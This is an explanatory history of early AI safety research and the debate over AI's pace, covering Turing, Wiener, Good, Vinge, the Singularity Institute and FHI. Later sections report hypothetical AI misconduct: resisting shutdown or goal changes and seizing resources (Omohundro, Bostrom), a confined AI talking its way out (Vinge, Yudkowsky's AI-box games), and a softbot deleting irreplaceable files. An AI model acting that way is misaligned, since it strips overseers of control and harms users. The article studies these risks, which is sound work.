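# The early history of AI safety research and the debate over the pace of AI progress

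## What do "AI safety" and "the pace of AI progress" mean?

AI safety is research meant to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The pace of AI progress is how fast those systems improve and how fast the resources behind them and their use grow. That pace affects how long researchers have to make advanced AI safe before somebody builds it.

### Safety, alignment and the levels of AI

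People use "AI safety" in a broad and a narrow sense. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for the broad sense, in which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, misinformation, loss of privacy, AI-assisted terrorism and machines that escape human control. The paper also documents a narrower use, common among researchers and organisations in the field, which reserves the term wholly or mainly for catastrophic harm from future systems. The sense a writer uses affects when the field seems to have begun.

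An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An attack that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, uses the term "AI existential safety" for efforts to keep AI from posing risks with at least as much moral weight as extinction.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, define it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They add that the humans may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole. These people can want different things, so a system that faithfully helps a user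 write malicious software is aligned with that user but unsafe for everybody else. Misalignment can also arise without anyone intending harm. Developers train systems towards a measurable objective, which may be a poor stand-in for what they wanted. For example, a chatbot rewarded for users' approval may flatter them when it should correct them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though no single definition is generally accepted. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Small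 differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. According to Burden, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. One way it might arrive is through an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI.

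### Models, training and agents

Nearly all the systems at issue are machine-learning models. A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It does this using a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than rules written by hand. Training changes the weights over many examples to reduce the program's errors. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so the term covers different models from one year to the next.

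A language model predicts the next word in a text from the words before it. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which takes weeks or months and, for the leading models, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then train it further, partly by rewarding the kinds of output that people prefer. Many tasks can take the form of continuing a text, so a single model can translate, summarise and write computer code.

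A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. It needs more computing power per use but does markedly better in mathematics, programming and science. An AI agent combines a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human oversight. A person usually reads an ordinary chatbot's answer before anything happens, so an agent is more likely to act on a mistake before anyone has checked it.

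### What "pace" can refer to

Someone who calls AI progress fast may be talking about the resources that go into AI, what AI systems can do, or how people use them. These can change at different rates.

Inputs are the computing power, data, money and research effort that developers use. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the models that use the most of it grows about fivefold a year. Better algorithms add to the effect of this growth because they reach the same performance with less compute. This efficiency gain is hard to measure, and the estimate ranges from twofold to sixfold a year.

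Measured capability is what a system can do when tested. Most tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that anyone can use to score and compare systems. Another approach is to measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete had been doubling roughly every seven months.

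Capability does not grow in proportion to inputs. The best-studied link between them is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, data or size. A tenfold increase in compute tends to bring a predictable improvement, but to get the same improvement again, a developer must multiply the compute again. Lower prediction error also does not guarantee a more valuable product. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, the model's technical gains were consistent with scaling laws.

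Real-world use of AI is harder to measure. Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, reports that 40% of US employees say they use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. Estimates for firms vary widely, partly because researchers define and measure adoption differently (*From the firm- to the application-level*, 2026). Counting users also doesn't show how much of their work has changed.

AI can gain a capability some years before people put it to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a path from methods and capabilities to products, early adoption and then adaptation, and stresses the big gap between models and products. The delay differs by profession, so a doctor who sees little change and a programmer who sees a great deal may both be right. According to Bengio and colleagues, programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release,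 while medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

### Four growth curves

In mathematics, "exponential" describes one of several shapes that growth can take, though people often use the word to mean just "fast". Over a long period, the shape of growth matters more than its initial speed.

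Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period:

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

Here x0 is the starting value, t is the elapsed time and d is the doubling time. Exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows by 2% a year takes about 35 years to double. For a yearly growth factor g, the doubling time in months is d = 12 · ln 2 / ln g. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so it doubles about every 5.2 months.

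If the longest task an AI system can complete today would take a person 1 hour, and that length doubles every 7 months, it will double four times in 28 months and reach 2^4 = 16 hours, or two working days. If it doubles every 4 months instead, it will double seven times in the same period and reach 2^7 = 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. The second result is eight times the first, and the ratio between them keeps doubling about every nine months. Disputes over whether a trend's doubling time is four months or seven are therefore about more than a technical detail.

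Hyperbolic growth is faster still, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Its simplest formula is x(t) = x0 / (1 − t/T), where T is a fixed date. If the 1-hour task length took 7 months to double for the first time, it would take 3.5 months to double again, then 1.75, and the formula would give an infinite value at month 14. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula can describe growth only for a limited period. People discuss hyperbolic growth in debates about AI because doubling times may shorten if better systems speed up the research that produces better systems, as in an intelligence explosion. "Superexponential" describes any growth with shortening doubling times, and Bengio and colleagues cite DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 as a real example.

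A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off at a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and t0 is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth begins to slow. Economists often use this curve to describe how a technology spreads. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a paper on the economic effects of rapid AI adoption, models capability as growing exponentially and the share of automatable tasks that firms automate as following a logistic curve. Both are assumptions of the model, not evidence that AI behaves this way.

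The table shows how task length grows from 1 hour along several curves. The sigmoid starts at almost the same rate as the 7-month exponential but has a ceiling of 32 hours.

| Month | Linear, 1 hour more every 7 months | Exponential, doubling every 7 months | Exponential, doubling every 4 months | Sigmoid, ceiling of 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
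| 14 | 3 | 4 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 21 | 4 | 8 | 38 | 6.6 |
| 28 | 5 | 16 | 128 | 10.9 |
| 42 | 7 | 64 | 1,448 | 21.6 |

For the first 14 months, an observer could hardly tell the sigmoid from the 7-month exponential, even though the sigmoid's inflection point is only 35 months from the start. This is because the term e^(−r(t − t0)) is so large long before t0 that the 1 beside it makes practically no difference, and without the 1 the formula is an exponential. The percentage by which the sigmoid falls below that early exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached: 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 10% at 10%, and 50% at the inflection point. Measurements of AI capability are seldom precise enough to reveal a gap of a few per cent.

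A good exponential fit to past data therefore cannot rule out a ceiling ahead. Nor can we predict when growth will stop just from knowing that it must stop some day. Bengio and colleagues give an example for each point. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The computing power of chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. That is some 25 doublings, or a factor of more than 30 million.

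Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. Hyperbolic growth curves upwards, linear growth flattens, and a sigmoid runs almost straight before it bends over. A logarithmic axis makes changes in trend easier to see, but it also makes large errors look small. On an axis that runs from seconds to days, a value that is double what it should be sits only slightly above the line.

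### Lead time

Safety research has a lead time, which is how long the work must run before its results can be used. Researchers have to learn the subject, try out methods and discard most of them, and then developers have to put the surviving methods into their systems. The pace of AI progress determines how capable those systems will be by then. A safety project that needs 28 months and starts when AI can complete 1-hour tasks would deliver its results when AI can complete 16-hour tasks on the slower trend in the example above, or 128-hour tasks on the faster one. Government preparations have a lead time too. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, observe that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, much of the institutional preparation that the RAND study describes would have to happen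 far faster than planned, or would come too late.

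## Who raised the problem of controlling intelligent machines before 2000?

Between the early 1950s and the 1990s, a few mathematicians and computer scientists wrote about losing control of intelligent machines. The English writer Samuel Butler had already warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors, and in 1942 Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being. The scientists added arguments about how people might lose control, and two of them designed software to prevent a small version of the problem.

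### Turing's broadcast

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, raised the problem in a radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them, then supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He said they would soon surpass human abilities, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as they do in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

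Turing made this remark in a talk on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester and named after the year it went on air. The text was published only after his death. Secondary histories often date the remark to 1950, the year of his much better-known paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and some combine sentences from the two texts into one quotation.

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another 1951 remark by Turing, about keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing thought people would feel greatly humbled even if that worked. He gave reasons to expect machines to become more capable than people but did not explain why such machines would act against human wishes.

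### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), offered an explanation that did not require a machine to have wishes of its own. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, which led many people to conclude that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

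Wiener's main counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also stopped periodically to review its earlier games and work out which weights went with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

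He then argued that a machine may work so fast that people understand what it did only long afterward, even if they can eventually understand all of it. An off switch does not help an operator who does not know in time that he should use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body.

For Wiener, the other half of the problem was the purpose given to the machine. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so its designers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country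 wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem. He also questioned haste in science generally, and called it naive to assume that the faster people put new powers to use, the better.

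The best-known reply, published in *Science* that September, came from Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher known for a checkers program that learned from its own play. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he answered that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out nothing that has not been put in, except when it occasionally malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

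Samuel was right about the machines of 1960. Wiener had claimed that the makers of the checkers programs did not have completely effective control over them. But a program that could beat its maker at checkers was still under control, because it could only choose moves and anyone could switch it off.

However, Samuel's reply fails to answer Wiener's main argument. The bottle factory has no will and ruins its owner by following its instructions exactly. The trouble starts with the subsidiary intentions Samuel described, because a programmer can specify a goal and the rules for pursuing it without foreseeing what they will lead to. Wiener did not think machines had to be malicious to be dangerous. In an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he attributed the danger to people's "intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do.

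Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962) began the abstract of his paper in *Artificial Intelligence* by calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". When a mathematician asked him to review an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He also endorsed Wiener's 1952 view that the danger came from machines embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings". The bottle factory is an example of this, so the two men disagreed more about how much harm could follow than about how machines go wrong.

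### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes in the Second World War, asked what would happen if machines took over the design of machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

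The famous version is Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965. The argument takes only a few lines, and it can be set out in steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities.
2. People can build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
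4. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than people can, so it could produce one better than itself.
5. The better machine could do the same, and so on, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is only a definition. Step 2 is an assumption, and Good spent much of the paper sketching how a machine might handle memory and meaning as a brain does. Step 3 is true but incomplete, because building a better machine may also take experiments, factories and money, which intelligence alone does not supply.

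Step 4 follows if a better design exists. People's best design so far is the machine itself, so a designer that far surpasses them should be able to improve on it. Step 5 also requires every new machine to find a better design within reach. Good knew that this might not happen. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered a "ceiling" on machine intelligence but thought it more likely than not that none existed. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, much as a business can grow too large. An editor of the volume added that even a very good artificial intelligence might be unable to solve some scientific problems for a very long time.

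The argument establishes that a feedback is possible in which better machines are better at designing machines. By "explosive" Good meant far faster than any earlier progress in any science, but none of the argument's five steps specifies a rate. If successive machines improved on their predecessors by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement would approach only about 21%. A later section covers the mathematics and the evidence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument with explicit premises. In his version, machines of human-level intelligence arrive "before too long", which he allows to mean within centuries, and the later steps may each take decades.

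Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave out this proviso, including the one on organism.earth. The proviso is odd because people would depend on the machine for instructions on how to control it, but could trust those instructions only if it was already docile. His earlier ideas were no more detailed. In 1962 he had suggested that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the United Nations, to avoid conflict between rival machines.

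In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, but nobody founded it. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. In 1982 he proposed a machine that would study many examples of behaviour that people call ethical and work out general theories of ethics from them.

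### Minsky, Vinge and the first safeguards in software

Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of AI research, had doubts about controlling intelligent machines long before he wrote about misinterpreted goals. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on the future of computers, quotes him as saying that it was unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He left open whether people could keep any control of them.

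In 1984 Minsky wrote an afterword to *True Names*, a story by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Like Wiener, he started from tales of wishes that come true in the wrong way, and warned that the more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. But Wiener had written as though people knew what they wanted and only had to communicate it. Minsky thought this was self-deception because human goals are ambiguous, so better communication between people and machines would not be enough. He saw the greatest risk in goal-seeking programs that make themselves more powerful, since a slight accident of design could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

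Vinge took up Good's argument in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching a "singularity" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, and he used the word only for the creation of superhuman intelligence. He wrote that the human race might become physically extinct if people could neither prevent nor confine the singularity.

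Vinge doubted that confinement would work. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years, as it experienced time, to devise helpful advice that would also set it free. He was hardly more hopeful about building in rules like Asimov's, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the dangerous ones. This added an economic problem to the technical one, though Vinge argued for it in a few sentences and offered no evidence.

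Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, considered the problem on a much smaller scale in their 1994 paper *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The paper dealt with "softbots", software agents that carried out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer. If a user asked a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, the quickest way might be to delete files that nobody had backed up. The softbot would then reach its goal but destroy work that the user could not replace.

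Weld and Etzioni let users add two kinds of instruction to a goal. "Dont-disturb" named a condition that the agent must not make false, for example that files without a backup stay where they are. "Restore" named a condition that the agent should put back afterwards if it had to change it while pursuing the goal. The planner, a program that looks for a series of actions that reaches the goal, checked the effects of each action against these instructions. If an action would break a "dont-disturb" condition, the planner had to add a step that made the action harmless, such as a backup, or find another plan. If it could do neither, the agent had to give up the goal. "Restore" was weaker, and the goal took priority over it.

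This was a working method, which none of the earlier writers had offered. But it required someone to think of the conditions worth protecting and to write down the effects of every action beforehand, which is feasible for computer commands but not for most of what happens in the world. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that defining harm was an open problem and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe.

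### Why no field formed

These writers founded no institute or journal, and they seldom built on each other's proposals. Some colleagues were hostile, including Samuel, who had a high standing in the field and dismissed the problem for two decades, but opinion was divided. In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published a poll of more than 60 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on intelligent machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. People who took the danger seriously were not rare, but hardly any of them did research on it.

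Early writers on controlling intelligent machines had little to study. Burden describes their thinking as speculation without the formal framework or observations that its claims needed. A researcher in 1970 could not test whether an ultraintelligent machine would be docile, or even say what such a test would look like. Weld and Etzioni made progress because they had agents that could delete files. The lack of anything to experiment on probably explains the slow early progress better than hostility does.

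Money was also short. British funding for AI shrank after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and researchers had to defend the claim that AI worked at all. Planning for the risks of highly capable machines would have been hard to justify to the same funders. People who wrote about the effects of computers on society usually had more immediate concerns, such as jobs and privacy. McCarthy, another of AI's founders, began *Social Consequences of Computer Technology* (1980) by observing that the "computer revolution", announced continuously since the 1950s, had not happened yet.

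The subject also had a reputation as fiction. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which introduced it to *Fortune* readers, began with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Good's standing as a statistician did little to change that reputation. Chalmers judges that Good's article went largely unappreciated at the time, and that most of the later discussion took place outside universities, in popular books and on internet forums.

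## Which institutions began full-time research on AI safety?

The association that Good proposed in 1970 never formed, and no institution worked full time on controlling advanced AI until 2000, when three people founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit in the United States. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University followed in 2005 but worked mainly on other subjects until about 2011. In 2012 these were still the only two major research institutes that dealt mostly with existential risk.

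The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) both grew out of the internet forums where people discussed Good's and Vinge's ideas in the 1990s. One forum was the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists who wanted to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds and extend life. Its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI.

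### An institute for building AI

Yudkowsky, who had left school to teach himself, was 20 when the institute opened. He wanted to bring about the singularity that Vinge had described. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources this would take and proposed an institution to pursue it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on a private website, its tax filings said its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" was the part of this plan that concerned safety. When the institute began to accept donations in 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in a Foresight Institute notice, *Singularity Institute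 receives tax-exempt status*, that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the singularity.

In the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them, once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He expected such a system to improve far beyond the human level, perhaps very quickly. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs, and he assumed that nobody could restrain it by force, which left the AI's own goals as the only protection.

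A sceptic might object that no definition of friendliness is good enough. An AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might turn the whole solar system into computer hardware to do so, killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that the example alarms us because we all recognise the outcome as unfriendly. We make that judgement with complicated machinery in our own minds, and an AI that fully understood the machinery could make it too.

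He also argued that programmers would not have to settle every case in advance. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI that shared their aim could find out the answer and direct traffic accordingly. As Burden describes the design, the AI's main goal would be to become more friendly, and it would keep revising its idea of friendliness based on experience.

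The weak point is the assumption that a system will be motivated to respect people's objections if it understands them. A system can know that people would object to a plan and carry it out anyway, so the designers would still have to make it care about the objection. Yudkowsky later called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

Two well-known futurists praised *Creating Friendly AI*. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI himself, called it the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in years, and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler was almost as enthusiastic. University researchers had less reason to read it, because Yudkowsky invented his own terms where standard ones existed and hardly cited earlier work, including Good's papers and the softbot safeguards of Weld and Etzioni.

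### The turn to safety

Yudkowsky dated his change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done if they had worked. He had already accepted that an AI needed to be Friendly, but had not really believed that the project could fail. He now concluded that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. He wrote that this was hard to say among people who wanted to build AGI, because they respected those who had a program or at least claimed to be ready to start one.

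Other developers told Yudkowsky that if they slowed down to work on safety, careless rivals would finish first. He had once used this argument too. He came to think that people found it persuasive because they could vividly imagine losing a race but could not imagine killing everyone by their own mistake. That may explain why developers liked the argument, but it does not refute it. If a careless rival would finish first, a careful developer who stops has not made anyone safer. Vinge had raised the same problem in 1993, and Yudkowsky does not solve it in his essay.

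Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, decided in 2002 that safety had to come first, but the institute moved away from building an AI more slowly, over the next decade. In 2003 it cancelled Flare, a programming language it had been developing for AI, but Yudkowsky was still looking for bright programmers that April. Its 2007 mission statement referred to developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI. In 2008 it supported OpenCog, a project to build general AI led by Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. Its 2013 mission statement still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary". Burden could not find a clear date for the change, and there probably was none.

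In 2002 Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's doubt that people could keep a superhuman mind confined. He played an AI in a sealed computer, and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. In both games that year, he persuaded the gatekeeper to let the AI out. The players kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. Two games between people are weak evidence about real machines, but they do count against the view that a human guard would certainly be enough.

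By 2004 Yudkowsky had turned to the question of whose wishes an AI should follow. Minsky had pointed out that people's goals are ambiguous even to themselves. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* addressed that kind of problem by proposing that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". "Extrapolated" refers to working out these better-informed wishes, and "coherent" means that the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

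Suppose someone asks for a drink from a bottle that he wrongly thinks contains water. An AI that followed his stated wish would hand him the bottle, but one that followed his extrapolated wish would warn him. Most cases are harder. People might still disagree after learning all the facts, and Burden notes that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement would be enough. No one could compute what billions of people would want under such conditions, either. Yudkowsky meant the idea as a guide to design rather than a blueprint.

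### Money, summits and a blog

For its first few years, the institute existed mainly to support Yudkowsky's research. It hired an executive director, Tyler Emerson, in 2004 and moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, then promised to match donations up to $100,000. Donations reached that limit in February 2006, and Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers.

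In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford University. The summits ran every year until 2012 and brought the institute into contact with technologists, donors and journalists. They covered AI safety alongside subjects such as neuroscience and human enhancement, so they also linked the institute to a much wider set of predictions about the future.

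Meanwhile Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts, known as the Sequences, about how people reason and go wrong. He thought this mattered for AI because engineers usually learn from failures, but a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. People would have to get the answer right beforehand by reasoning, so they would need to reason unusually well. In February 2009 he started LessWrong, a group blog meant to help people do that. Many of the institute's later visitors and recruits first heard of it there. Discussions on the site also led to a workshop on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions.

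The institute was poorly managed for much of this time. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel's gift. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute later recovered part of the money in court.

### Mathematics that few people could read

Between 2005 and 2007 Yudkowsky studied the mathematics of self-improving AI, with help at different times from Peter de Blanc, Nick Hay and Marcello Herreshoff. One of their problems came from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

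An AI that rewrites itself should make sure the new version will keep its goals. Suppose each version takes an action only after proving that the action is acceptable. To approve the new version, the old one has to show that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem makes this very difficult. If a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could show that everything it proves is true could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent system cannot show this about itself or about a successor that reasons by the same rules.

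The group published almost none of this work, partly because they did not want to help others build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Outsiders therefore could not check the results or build on them, and the institute had little to show sceptical computer scientists. The risk of publishing may have been small, since nobody was then close to building an AI that rewrote itself by proving theorems.

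The institute turned to academic publishing late. In March 2012 it had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had produced from 2001 to 2011. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, co-wrote one of them, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012). The paper used evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are too complex to write down easily. It recommended theories that define what is good for people by what they would prefer under ideal conditions, which is close to Yudkowsky's 2004 idea.

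In November 2012 the institute, later renamed MIRI, also held its first research workshop. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google (MIRI, 2013). They tried to get around limits like Löb's by letting a system assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Christiano was still developing the result a year later, as Muehlhauser said in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded.

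### The Future of Humanity Institute

Unlike the Singularity Institute, FHI had the standing of an old university. Its money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who wrote about the future. Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, and that a small part of it funded Bostrom's institute for three years.

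Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and fellow Extropian, was among the first people Bostrom hired. Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he admits is not unbiased, puts Martin's funding at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In the early years, the money paid for only three salaried researchers besides the director.

The first large project at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of improving people's mental abilities rather than on AI. It was part of a European Union programme on human enhancement. The staff also worked on existential risk and on how to reason about very uncertain matters. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters. According to Sandberg, the staff did some of this work mainly to bring in money and to produce papers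 that other academics would recognise. FHI had more academic readers than Yudkowsky, who had few, but its staff were often less free than he was to work on whatever they thought most important.

Yudkowsky and FHI were in contact from early on. He wrote a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press in 2008, and spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks that year. FHI also started Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published much of the Sequences before he founded LessWrong.

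FHI's focus on AI grew out of a book about existential risks in general that Bostrom began writing in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). By 2010 FHI's researchers had also come to think that AI and global catastrophes would matter more in the coming years than human enhancement. In January 2011 they held their first conference on AI, with speakers including Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. A second grant from Martin's school, £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, paid for work on the effects of future technology.

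Cambridge University followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which also studied dangers other than AI. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. Rees had earlier been a sceptic. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he placed Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture.

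### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Much of the research at these institutes consisted of arguments about an imaginary agent that chooses whatever action it expects to produce the most value by its own measure. Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclip factories, because people and cities contain material it can use.

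Asking for exactly one million paperclips would not necessarily correct the goal, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. Burden explains how it could keep counting, and convert the planet into counting equipment, to make an error ever less likely. This goes wrong for the same reason as Wiener's bottle factory, but the machine is far more capable.

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the most general form of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess cannot win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running. It also has a reason to acquire resources, to improve itself and to stop people from changing its goal, since a robot with a different goal would win fewer games. Omohundro's argument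 supplied a motive that Turing's prediction lacked, one that requires neither malice nor a survival instinct.

Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with almost any final goal will tend to pursue such aims. He added the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, in reply to people who expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to be wise and kind. If intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and most goals give a machine reason to seek resources and resist correction, then a more intelligent machine may be more dangerous.

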